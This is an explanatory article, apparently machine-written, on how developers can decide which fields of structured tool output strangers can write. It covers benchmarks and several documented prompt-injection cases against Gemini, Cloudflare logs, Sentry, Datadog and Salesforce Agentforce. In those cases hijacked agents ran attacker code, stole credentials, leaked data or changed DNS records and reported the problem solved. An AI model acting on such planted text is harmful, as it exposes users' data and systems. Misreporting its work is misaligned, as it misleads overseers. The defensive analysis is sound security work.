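# Which fields of structured tool output an AI agent should treat as attacker-controlled

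## What does an agent see when a tool returns structured data?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, read a web page or transfer money. The data a tool returns is its tool output. This is usually a structured record made up of named values, called fields. An email record, for instance, has one field for the sender and another for the body. The mail service generates some of these values, and strangers write others. A field is attacker-controlled if someone other than the user, the developer or the service can choose all or part of its value. Text planted in such a field can change what the agent does next, so developers have to work out which fields a stranger can write and whether filtering only those fields is enough.

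### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The user makes a request, such as asking when Thursday's meeting starts. The application passes that request to the model along with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the available tools. The model then either answers or requests a tool call, naming the tool and supplying its arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself. In Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the guide to a widely used library for open models, the application executes the call and appends the result to the conversation. The application then sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

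*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversation as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user, assistant (the model) or tool. Before each query, the agent joins these messages into a single string. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, software converts the messages into one sequence of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and often adds special tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it has. These markers differ from model to model. So the boundary between the user's request and a stranger's email is a handful of tokens in a longer sequence.

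The record goes into that sequence as text. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* says that a tool result should typically be a string, in JSON, plain text or any other format the developer chooses, and that the model interprets it. Nothing in this procedure trims the record to what the task requires. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs one email address and calls a contact lookup, which also returns a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments. All of that enters the model's context and is still there when the model makes later decisions, because the model receives the conversation so far at every turn.

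### Keys, values and schemas

A simple email record might look like this:

```json
{
  "email_id": "1042",
  "sender": "dana@example.com",
  "subject": "Thursday's meeting",
  "body": "Can we start at ten instead of nine?"
}
```

The format is JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets out the current standard. Curly brackets enclose an object, which is a collection of pairs, each with a name (also called a key) and a value. A value can be a string of characters, a number, true, false, null, an array (an ordered list) or another object, so data can be nested. An inbox can be an array of email objects, and the sender in the example could be an object containing a display name and an address.

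A schema is a machine-readable statement of which fields a record has and what type and format each value must take. *Creating your first schema*, the tutorial for JSON Schema, the most common schema language for JSON, uses a product catalogue as its example. The schema requires each product to have an identifier, a name and a price, which must be a number above zero. A program called a validator checks a record against the schema and rejects it if, for example, the price is missing. Schemas can also include titles and descriptions, but these don't constrain the data.

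These rules all concern form, and none of the keywords in the tutorial records who wrote a value. If a schema for the email record requires the body to be a string, a body containing an attack passes validation, just as a lunch invitation would. A schema can still help with security, because a field that accepts only a number leaves little room for planted text, but it does not identify which fields an attacker controls.

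Some systems keep a structured copy of the record beside the text. One is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools. *Structured Output*, part of the documentation for its Python toolkit, describes a tool result that has a text copy for the model and a structured copy, with exact fields, for the application around it. The server checks the result against the tool's output schema before sending it, so a weather record that lacks its humidity value, for instance, produces an error.

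Not every server supplies both copies. *MCP tool results*, a June 2026 survey of the source code of 22 open-source servers, lists the GitHub server as sending only JSON text, with no output schema for any tool. To handle GitHub's fields differently from one another, an application must first parse the text, and it has no published schema to check the fields against.

### Where a field ends

A parser, the program that turns JSON text into data a computer can work with, recovers the fields easily by applying the grammar mechanically. A string begins with a quotation mark and ends at the next one that isn't escaped, meaning marked as an ordinary character by a preceding backslash. The standard requires the program that generates the JSON to escape every quotation mark inside a value. If it does, nothing Dana types in the body of her email can end the body field. Parsers differ in some unusual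 cases. When an object contains two fields with the same name, Bray notes, many parsers report only the last, while others report an error or return both. But each parser follows fixed rules that a developer can look up.

A language model receives the brackets and quotation marks in structured data as tokens like any others, and predicts what comes next. Any sense it has of where a field such as the body ends is inferred from patterns in its training. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A developer can use parameterised queries to send a database its commands and data separately, and the database will then never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated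 in the way that attacks on databases have been, and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do.

### Two kinds of injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack placed in content an agent reads during its task, rather than in the user's request. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early paper on the indirect form. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides indirect attacks into two categories.

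In instruction injection, the model treats planted text as a command. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward confidential messages to an outsider, and the model abandons the user's task to do so. Most published defences address this kind of attack.

In agent data injection, the model mistakes planted text for trusted data, such as the name of a record's author. The agent continues the user's task using false information. For example, it might act on a stranger's comment because the comment appears to come from the project's maintainer.

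Choi and colleagues also put the difference in symbols. Let *I* stand for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. Slightly simplified, a successful attack of each kind looks like this:

```
Instruction injection:  model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I + A, T, U)
Agent data injection:   model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I, T + A, U)
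```

The sign ≈ means that the model's two outputs are almost the same. In the first line, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions, and in the second, as if it were part of the trusted data. A defence that only stops *A* from acting as an instruction does not prevent the second case. Using this notation also requires sorting the fields into *T* and *U* first. For the email record, Choi and colleagues put the identifier and sender in *T* and the subject and body in *U*, which is debatable.

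### The usual threat model

Choi and colleagues adopt their threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, from earlier work. In this model, the agent, the tools and the services behind them all work as designed, so the mail provider does not forge records and the tool does not tamper with them. But the service hosts content written by other people, and the attacker is one of them. The attacker can send an email or post a review but cannot alter the system prompt or the user's request. Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives its records.

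Costa and colleagues make similar assumptions, and also assume that the adversary can observe the effects of certain tool calls, as when an agent's web search shows up in a site's visitor statistics. This matters for attacks that aim to extract private data. They also point out that models can misread the user's intention or make a needless call even when all the data is trustworthy, so an agent's bad action is not proof of an attack.

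Tool descriptions are treated as trusted here, although they may not be trustworthy. The names, descriptions and schemas of tools are usually in the context of the planner, the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next. *SPA* (2026) treats them as a separate attack surface because a malicious description can steer the planner before any tool returns anything.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

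Most of the figures in this field come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has a set of simulated services filled with invented data, and 97 tasks that a user might plausibly give an agent, such as counting the appointments on a certain day. It also has a list of attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, and pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same suite. The first version had 629 pairs. The versions in use in 2026 have 949, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down by suite.

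| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | Workplace chat, web pages, files | 21 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 16 | 144 | 144 |

All the growth has been in Workspace, which now supplies 59% of the pairs, so a result pooled over the whole benchmark mostly reflects tasks involving email, calendars and files. Even so, *AutoPI* (November 2026) notes that most published defences still report results on AgentDojo. The US government's AI institute also extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*.

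Each environment in Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark contains placeholders where an outsider's text would naturally appear. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives email bodies and file contents as examples. The benchmark fills the placeholders with attack text and gives the agent the user's task. By default, the model receives tool output as YAML, a text format for structured data. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

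The benchmark's builders placed the attack text where a third party could realistically write and where the agent would read it during the task. This is sensible, but it means the builders have already decided which fields are attacker-controlled. A defence can get a perfect score without being tested against hostile values in the fields they considered safe.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack under way. Judging an agent requires both numbers, because an agent that refuses to call any tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Yu and colleagues divide the attack success rate by the utility under attack, which gives the number of successful attacks per completed task.

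Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent completes it without harmful side effects. *SecOPD* scores the user's task on its own, so the same run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

A low attack success rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. AgentDojo is designed to take in new attacks over time, but many evaluations reuse a fixed set. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts the attack text to the defence under test. One filter that had cut the success rate of fixed attacks to 0% let 28% of the adapted ones through.

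An attack's success also depends on where its text appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed identical attack text either in a tool's output or in its description. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases through the output and 74.6% through the description. With GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed, so a model's good record on tool output is weak evidence that it is safe when the same text arrives by another route.

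## How do you decide which fields an attacker can write?

AgentDojo's builders decided in advance where a stranger's text could appear. A developer who connects an agent to a real service has to work this out for each field by asking who can choose its value and within what limits. The limits matter because a stranger who can write a paragraph can do far more than one who can only pick "high" or "low" from a menu.

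Trust has to be decided field by field because a trustworthy service can return a stranger's text. Hirschberg (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)*, argues that companies tend to trust their ticket system or customer database as a whole because the system is what they reviewed and installed. Hirschberg, whose company ARMO sells monitoring for AI agents, sorts the fields a typical AI support agent reads by who can write them. The support team sets a ticket's status, but any customer can write its body. The company's software generates an order number, while the customer types the shipping notes at checkout. Hirschberg labels account notes untrusted because a program that processes incoming email can write to them, even though they look internal because sales staff write them too.

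### Two labels, or a set of writers

Choi and colleagues define trusted data as data the tool or agent generates by its own internal logic. Untrusted data is anything an attacker can control directly or indirectly, including material a tool retrieves from outside and passes on with little or no change. In their email record, everything except the subject and body values is trusted, including the keys, which the mail tool assigns.

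These definitions can overlap. One of their examples of trusted data is the URL in a web page's record. The tool fills in that field, and the address is accurate, but whoever runs the site chose the domain name and path. A single "trusted" label doesn't distinguish between whether a value is accurate and who chose its text.

Costa and colleagues start with the same two labels, then offer a more detailed version. Their integrity label, which shows who could have influenced a piece of data, can be the set of its possible writers. If Alice and Bob can both edit a document, its label is {Alice, Bob}, even if only Alice has ever edited it. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result's label includes the possible writers of every source. A label can cover a whole record, a single field or a group of fields.

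If the developer records the set of people who could have written each field, they don't have to decide once and for all who counts as an attacker. Text that only Dana could have written may be good enough for arranging a meeting with Dana, but not for changing the bank details on an invoice. For a comment on a public website, the set may include everyone who can open an account.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a scheme that falls between these two. It sorts content into five levels. From highest to lowest, they are material merged into the project's code; content from the project's owners, members and collaborators; content from outside contributors; content from users with no history in the project; and content from accounts the project has blocked. Maintainers can raise or lower an item's level, for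 example by adding a label. The levels apply to whole objects, such as an issue or a comment, so a title and a body share one level.

The account that posts a text may not belong to the person who wrote it. GitHub Next's built-in list of trusted bots includes Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses. These proposals usually quote release notes by the packages' maintainers, so the maintainers can write text that Dependabot posts. The scheme also approves everything in a private repository, which could include a customer's complaint that an employee has pasted into an issue.

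### An email, field by field

This table applies the writer question to the email record from the previous section, along with a few fields that mail tools often add.

| Field | Who chooses the value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The mail service, if it is the service's own record number | Fixed format |
| Sender's display name | The sender | Almost any text |
| Sender's address | The sender, though the receiving service may check the domain | Address format |
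| Subject | The sender | Almost any text |
| Body | The sender, and anyone the sender quotes or forwards | Almost any text |
| Date sent | The sender's software | Date format |
| Time received | The receiving service | Date format |
| Attachment name | The sender | Almost any text |

The subject and body have the same classification that Choi and colleagues gave them. So does the identifier, unless the tool returns the email's Message-ID header in that field. The sender's side normally creates that header, so the agent would be receiving a string from outside.

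The sender field is harder to classify. Choi and colleagues say the mail service's backend generates its value. In ordinary internet mail, though, the sending program writes the From line as part of the message, and the receiving service passes it on. The line usually contains an address and a display name, which is free text. Anyone can open an account under the name of the recipient's manager, and a mail service that is working correctly will deliver that name.

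Three standards give the sender's address some protection. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM lets a domain sign its messages. DMARC connects those checks to the domain in the From line and lets the owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails. A DMARC pass is good evidence that the message came from a system the domain's owner has authorised. But DMARC doesn't check the display name or the part of the address before the @ sign, which is left to the domain's own controls. An attacker can also register a lookalike domain and pass the check with it. And if a domain's owner hasn't asked receivers to act on failures, mail with a false address may still reach the inbox.

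In the sender field, only the domain is reliable, and only if the message has passed DMARC. This fits Choi and colleagues' threat model, because a mail provider can work as designed and still deliver unauthenticated mail. A safer record would put the display name, address and authentication result in separate fields. The authentication result has to come from the receiving server, since a sender can forge a header showing a pass.

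Choi and colleagues also classify fields differently in one of their experiments, which tests models on single tool responses. They count only an email's body as untrusted, and treat its subject and sender as trusted fields that an attacker tries to forge. They also count an issue's title and a calendar event's start time as trusted, though the person sending an invitation normally picks the start time. This does little harm to their measurement of whether text planted in one field can pass for the value of another. However, a developer who copied the list into a filter would let strangers' subjects and titles through unchecked.

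### A GitHub comment, field by field

On GitHub, an issue is a discussion thread about a bug or a request. In a public repository, anyone with an account can usually comment. A shortened comment record looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": 88123,
  "user": { "login": "dana-dev", "id": 5021 },
  "author_association": "CONTRIBUTOR",
  "created_at": "2026-11-03T09:14:00Z",
  "reactions": { "total_count": 2 },
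  "body": "Reinstalling the package fixed this for me."
}
```

Choi and colleagues treat the author's name and role as trusted and the body as untrusted. This matters because a developer may ask a coding agent to apply only the fix a maintainer suggested, and the agent relies on the name and role to find it.

GitHub generates the two `id` numbers and the `created_at` time. A stranger can influence these values only by choosing when to post.

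The account's owner chooses the username in `login`. GitHub limits ordinary usernames to 39 letters, digits and hyphens, which is enough for a short phrase or a close imitation of a maintainer's name. In *How to scan GitHub Actions workflows for security issues*, GitHub warns against hardcoding a list of trusted usernames, because people lose their permissions over time and an attacker can claim an abandoned name. The numeric user ID doesn't transfer to whoever claims the name, so it is the better field to check.

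GitHub sets `author_association` from a fixed list, based on the account's relationship to the repository, so a commenter can't type "OWNER" into it. But an outsider can become a contributor by getting one change accepted, such as a spelling fix. The value is then accurate but weak evidence of good intentions. GitHub Next places contributors below its approved level for agents.

GitHub also calculates the reaction count, but almost any user can add a reaction in a public repository. An agent that treated popular comments as vetted would be relying on strangers' reactions.

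The commenter writes the comment's body, and anyone with write access to the repository can edit it later. In the notation of Costa and colleagues, its label is therefore the commenter plus everyone with write access. The additional writers matter little for a stranger's comment, but they mean that a comment under a maintainer's name may include text someone else wrote.

Values can also change after someone has checked them. GitHub describes an attack in which an outsider submits a harmless pull request (a proposed change to the code), waits for approval and then replaces the code before an automated job runs. A job that looks up the change by branch name gets whatever the branch contains at that moment, while one that uses the commit hash, which identifies a specific version, gets the code the reviewer saw. So the developer should also ask how long a writer can keep changing the value.

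### Classes of field

The same few kinds of field recur across services.

| Class | Examples | Who chooses the value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the service | Comment number, time received, error code | The service, although an outsider may trigger the event |
| Free text from third parties | Email body, product review, issue description | An outsider, with almost no limits |
| Short values from third parties | Title, username, file name, branch name | An outsider, with limits on length or characters |
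| Values copied from a client's request | Browser identification, requested file path | Whoever sent the request |
| Values derived from untrusted data | Summary, extracted address, average rating | A program or model, under the influence of whoever wrote its input |
| Keys that users can name | Custom properties, file names that serve as keys | Whoever created the property or file |

Short values are easy to overlook because they resemble labels. Services restrict their format for their own reasons, and those restrictions may not stop an attack. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, notes that a branch name can't include spaces or colons but can still inject a command into a carelessly written script. An email address can do the same because its format is loose. Language models can read words without spaces between them, so character restrictions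 designed to protect other software do little to protect a model.

Values copied from a request look like machine output because a machine wrote the rest of the record. For example, a browser visiting a website sends a line of text identifying itself, called the user agent. The server logs this line as received, and the visitor's software can put anything in it. The next section describes attacks through such fields that researchers have documented.

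A derived value, such as a summary, can still be influenced by the original text even when it no longer contains that text. For example, a summary of a dishonest email can repeat the dishonest part. Choi and colleagues' definition of untrusted data mentions material that has undergone little or no transformation, but it also covers indirect control, so summarizing text doesn't necessarily make it safe. By default, Costa and colleagues give a model's response the combined labels of everything the model read, because they can't reliably tell which inputs shaped which parts of the output.

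Ordinary programs also derive values from untrusted data. GitHub analyzed thousands of popular add-ons for its automation service and produced 62 models of sources of untrusted data and 129 models of components that pass data from an input to an output. One kind of source is an add-on that extracts a command or structured data from an issue's text. Whoever wrote the issue chose the contents of the output, even if the output is a neatly structured record.

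Keys are trusted in the email example because the mail tool assigns them, but not every tool assigns its own keys. GitHub's API for gists (small shared files) returns an object whose keys are the file names. Amazon's storage service lets whoever uploads a file choose the names of its metadata fields. Programs that convert spreadsheets to JSON often take the keys from the top row. A JSON key is a string, so it can hold any text that a string value can, and a filter that checks only values will miss malicious text in a key.

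### Are numbers and identifiers safe?

Hirschberg recommends listing the fields that return free text and leaving out numbers, enumerations (values from a fixed list) and structured identifiers. This common rule makes a long inventory much shorter.

Costa and colleagues provide the best argument for considering a field's data type. They rank types of data by how much information each can carry, with a yes/no value at the bottom, an enumeration above it and a string of unlimited length at the top. A yes/no answer extracted from an untrusted email gives the email's author at most one bit of influence. A developer could reasonably let the agent act on that answer but not on a string from the same email.

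A field with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A priority field with eight levels carries 3 bits, while a 39-character GitHub username can carry about 200. An attacker can't fit an instruction to forward someone's mail into 3 bits. Numbers and enumerations are usually too small to carry an injected instruction, provided that software enforces the type and the attacker can't add options to the list.

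Identifiers are harder to classify. GitHub assigns comment numbers, but people make up branch names, package names and sellers' product codes. The documentation may describe both kinds as an "ID" or "name" of type string, so a developer can't tell them apart by type alone.

Dates have the same problem. Some developers tried to protect their automated jobs by checking that the latest commit was older than the comment that approved it. GitHub calls this check unreliable because an attacker can forge a commit's date. GitHub's own server supplies the comment's time, but the two timestamps can look alike in a record.

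A small value can also do harm without containing an instruction. One bit is enough to decide whether a payment goes ahead. If customers can set the priority of their own tickets, a dishonest customer can mark every complaint as urgent to get it handled first. A supplier chooses the amount on its invoice, so an agent that pays without checking can be overcharged even though the amount is a valid number. Choi and colleagues would not call this agent data injection, since the model hasn't mistaken the value for something else, but the money is still lost. Counting bits measures how much text a field can hold, while the harm depends on what the agent does with the value.

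The bits an attacker controls also add up across records. A stranger who can create one record can often create fifty, which gives them control of fifty small values, and of the total if the agent counts them.

Finally, a field documented as a number is safe only if its value is actually a number. A tool with no output schema can return a sentence even if the field is documented as an integer. GitHub advises developers using its automation service to check values that come from untrusted files, for example by confirming that a value is a number and not a string.

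A developer doesn't need to treat a field as attacker-controlled if the service itself generates the value and no outsider can influence it. The same is true of a field that an outsider does control if software restricts it to a known set of values, all of them harmless for the agent's task. A ticket's priority, for example, may be harmless to an agent that writes weekly statistics but not to one that issues refunds.

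### Two published lists

GitHub has kept a list of untrusted fields since before AI agents were common. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs scripts called workflows when events occur in a repository, such as someone opening an issue, and gives each workflow a record of the event. If a workflow pastes a value from that record into a command, an attacker who chose the value may be able to run their own commands.

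GitHub's *Script injections* tells developers to treat event data as potentially untrusted and says that such fields typically end in `body`, `default_branch`, `email`, `head_ref`, `label`, `message`, `name`, `page_name`, `ref` or `title`. Only a few of these hold long free text, so the list is much wider than the common rule. Lobacevski also names some values that the person triggering an event is unlikely to control or use for an injection: the name of the repository receiving the change, the hash of a set of changes and the number of a pull request.

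The endings are a good starting point for an agent that reads GitHub data, because the same people write each field whether a script or a model reads it. But they are only approximate. The ending `name` also matches the receiving repository's name, which Lobacevski considers low-risk. Users choose their own usernames, but those fields end in `login` and don't match. The names of the files in a pull request may not appear in the event record at all, but GitHub treats an add-on that returns them as a source of untrusted data. GitHub's code scanner uses a table of the individual event properties that users can control, with a kind recorded for each, rather than relying on endings alone.

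Whether an attacker can write a field sometimes depends on how the data arrived. Workflows can save files, called artifacts, for other workflows to use. GitHub says not every artifact is untrusted. But if a stranger's pull request could have started the workflow that produced an artifact, the developer should assume that the stranger could have written it.

Developers can also mistake a list of permitted values for a list of trusted fields. GitHub's *Templating*, a guide to its newer agent-based workflows, lists the values a developer may insert into a model's prompt. It allows event properties as a group and offers sanitized copies of titles and bodies. The stated purpose of the restrictions is to keep secrets away from the model. A value on the list is therefore one that GitHub doesn't regard as secret, but an attacker may still have written it.

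The second precedent, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026), describes an agent that investigates break-ins at Amazon's cloud service. Whenever someone touches a decoy storage folder, with names that suggest valuable contents, the agent reads the log. An intruder who suspects a trap can write text that ends up in the log, knowing that a defender's model may read it.

They divide the nine log fields that they use into two sets:

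| Provider-derived | Client-supplied |
|---|---|
| Time of the event | Name of the requested file (the object key) |
| Source address | User agent |
| Access key identifier | |
| Identity of the account or role (the principal) | |
| Storage folder (the bucket) | |
| Type of action | |
| Error code | |

The cloud provider computes some fields from the authenticated request and records others exactly as the client sent them. Manivannan and Alharthi's system groups events by intruder using only the source address, access key, principal and bucket, so the wording of a file name can't affect the grouping. They compared their design with six earlier systems and found none that treated client-supplied data as untrusted.

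Their prototype uses the split only for the grouping. They recommend shortening and escaping the client-supplied fields and marking them as data before the model reads them, but the prototype does none of this. Their ten test scenarios did not include planted instructions either, so the split is carefully reasoned but untested.

An intruder can also influence provider-derived fields. The intruder decides when to act, from which address and on which folder, although these choices leave little room for text. The principal leaves more room because, when someone uses temporary credentials, Amazon's log adds a session name to the principal's identifier, and whoever requested the credentials may have been free to choose that name. Like the sender field of an email, the principal then has two writers, so the session name belongs in the client-supplied column even though the rest of the identifier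 does not.

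## Which fields that look machine-generated have carried attackers' text?

Several of the client-supplied fields just described have carried attacks on real products. So have fields that look even more like a system's own output, such as an error analysis written by the vendor's AI. Security researchers built and tested all seven attacks covered here, which date from December 2024 to August 2026. None required breaking into the service that supplied the record.

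### Request headers in logs

The user agent line that a browser sends has carried attacks into two cloud companies' logs.

The user agent field of a log entry carried an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for people who run software on its cloud, which can summarize logs. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers put the attack in the user agent of a request to a test program on Google's cloud, and Google's logging service recorded it. When the researchers then played the victim and asked Gemini about the log entry, its summary included the attacker's message and a phishing link. An outsider could have done this without an account, because any service open to the internet logs the requests it receives.

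A general question about recent activity could lead Gemini to read the poisoned entry, even if the victim didn't pick it out. The interface also hid the full entry unless the user expanded it, so someone reading the summary was unlikely to see where the link came from.

Tenable worded the attack text so that Gemini would read it as outside the user agent field, a mistake a parser would not make with a properly escaped value. Tenable also suggested that an attacker could have Gemini look up misconfigured resources and put the results in a link. It argued that this should work because Gemini had the necessary permissions, which is weaker evidence than its demonstration of the phishing link.

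The other attack used a firewall's log. Cloudflare blocks dangerous requests before they reach its customers' websites and logs them word for word. In August 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, showed that an agent reading this log could mistake a blocked request for a genuine finding. SC Media identifies the user-agent field as the one that carried the attacker's text.

In *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Coker (2026) describes an agent that changed a company's DNS records and reported the problem as solved after an analyst asked it to review blocked requests. DNS records direct a company's web traffic and email, so an attacker could have used the change to divert both.

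The firewall correctly blocked the request before it reached the website. A developer might trust a firewall's log more than most logs, yet almost everyone whose text appears in it was blocked by the firewall. SC Media describes a demonstration with the coding agent Cursor, which had permission to read the logs and change the account. Coker reports that the attack also succeeded nine times out of ten against Anthropic's Claude Code, in the setup that Cloudflare recommends. Both results are for the products as of mid-2026.

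### Error reports and alerts that anyone can submit

Sentry collects error reports from other companies' software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a report, using a key that anyone can read in the page's source. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish because it only allows sending reports, not reading them. But anyone with the key can report an error that never happened.

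Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how coding agents handled such reports. A developer asked the agent to fix the open errors, and the agent fetched them through Sentry's Model Context Protocol server. The false report contained text that looked like Sentry's advice on resolving the error. The agent followed it and ran the researchers' code on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions. An attacker's code could have taken cloud credentials and access tokens for private code.

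Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, says the planted text was in the error report's message and in the names of its context keys. The context holds extra details about the crash, and whoever submits the report can name its keys. A filter that checked only values would have missed part of this attack.

The attack has features of both kinds of injection. The agent obeyed a planted command, and the command was persuasive because it looked like guidance from Sentry. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop them, possibly because the text didn't look untrusted. Muncaster reports an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with keys that an outsider could use to submit false reports, but that count gives little indication of how many had an agent reading the reports.

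Datadog, another monitoring service, has a similar key for use in web pages. Coker reports that Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys in public and showed that an outsider could use one to plant a false diagnostic alert. An agent read the alert when an engineer asked it to check for errors. According to SecurityWeek, the agent then ran code and stole cloud credentials.

Tenet's August research included another attack on Sentry, through Seer, Sentry's own AI for analysing errors. Seer read a false report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then trusted that conclusion and ran the malicious code. Sentry's software really had generated the text the agent read, so a developer who checked only which program produced it would have trusted it. Under the rule that Costa and colleagues use, Seer's analysis would carry the same label as the report it was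 based on.

### A web form and a search history

Many companies use Salesforce to keep track of customers. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets a visitor to a company's website fill in a form, which creates a record of a potential customer, or lead. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions in the form's Description field. The Hacker News (2025) describes how an employee then asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, to process the new leads. The agent did so, but it also followed the hidden instructions and looked up sensitive information about leads for the attacker.

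A description is plainly free text, so an agent can tell from the field's type that it could contain an attacker's text. Its location is more misleading, because the agent finds the stranger's text in the company's own customer database, alongside records that employees wrote.

The attack also needed a way to send the data out. Salesforce had a list of permitted web domains, but one had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

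Tenable found that attackers could insert text into the search history Gemini used to personalize its answers. A malicious website could add searches containing instructions to a visitor's Chrome history without the visitor typing anything. When the visitor later used Gemini, it followed those instructions and put private details, such as the visitor's location, in a link that would send them to the attacker if the visitor clicked it.

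Gemini wouldn't process a search that was too long, but this gave little protection because a site could add several shorter ones. A developer would probably trust search history as much as the user's own request. The history accurately recorded searches the browser had begun, but the user hadn't chosen the words.

### What the vendors changed

| Product | Field with the planted text | Who could write it | Response |
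|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | User agent in a log | Anyone able to reach a public service | Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries |
| Gemini search personalization | Past searches | A website the user visited | Google rolled back the model and continued to strengthen the feature |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Description of a lead | Anyone filling in the web form | Salesforce enforced a list of trusted URLs and secured the expired domain |
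| Sentry with a coding agent | Error message and context keys | Anyone with the public key | Sentry blocked one specific string |
| Sentry's Seer | AI analysis of an error | Anyone with the public key, indirectly | Tenet reported it in June 2026 and advised customers on precautions |
| Cloudflare | User agent in the firewall log | Anyone sending the site a request | Same as for Seer |
| Datadog | Diagnostic alert | Anyone with the public key | Same as for Seer |

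Google's change to Cloud Assist restricts what the assistant can display. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) dates the report to December 19, 2024 and Google's confirmation of the fix to March 5, 2025. Salesforce restricted where its agent could send data. Neither change, as described, stops a stranger's text from reaching the model.

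Before Tenable's research, Google had restricted the links and images through which Gemini might leak data. Tenable still extracted a test user's details by having Gemini's browsing tool request a web address that contained them. Google has since blocked that method too.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry instead blocked a single string in incoming text, which stops the exact attack that contains it but does little against a reworded one.

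Sentry's problem is difficult because its customers need reports from browsers, which can't keep a key secret, and a program can crash with almost any text in its error message. The Next Web attributes the flaw largely to how agents handle outside data, since support tickets and documentation carry the same risk. Sentry could still tell agents which parts of a record a client submitted. That wouldn't make the text safe, but it would let developers treat it differently from Sentry's own guidance.

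Coker reports that Tenet's advice to customers includes blocking outbound network connections by default and requiring a person to approve every command. The network restriction would stop an agent from downloading an attacker's code or sending stolen data to an unknown server. It wouldn't necessarily stop the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changes the DNS records through an interface it has permission to use. Human approval could stop that attack if the reviewer notices that nobody asked for the change.

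### Accurate records of a stranger's words

In most of these cases the trusted system repeated exactly what it had received. Manivannan and Alharthi say that cloud providers should record client-supplied text faithfully, and a log that silently rewrote an intruder's request would be poor evidence in an investigation. But an accurate log entry shows only that someone sent the text, not that the text is true or that anyone should act on it. Seer is the exception, because it restated the stranger's text in a form that no longer looked like an outsider's.

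Agents that investigate attacks have to read text the intruder wrote. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) placed 200 hostile prompts inside text that looked like log entries and asked an open model with 14 billion parameters to identify them. It caught 25%. A proxy that screened the text with additional model calls raised the detection rate to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines, but the median time per check rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The prompts came from public collections used to test whether models will comply with harmful requests. A false error report in Sentry's style would probably be harder to detect, because it resembles what the agent expects to find.

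None of this shows how common such attacks are. Researchers tend to examine popular products, and they publish when they find a flaw but rarely report which fields turned out to be safe. Companies that sell security also have a commercial reason to publicize dramatic findings.

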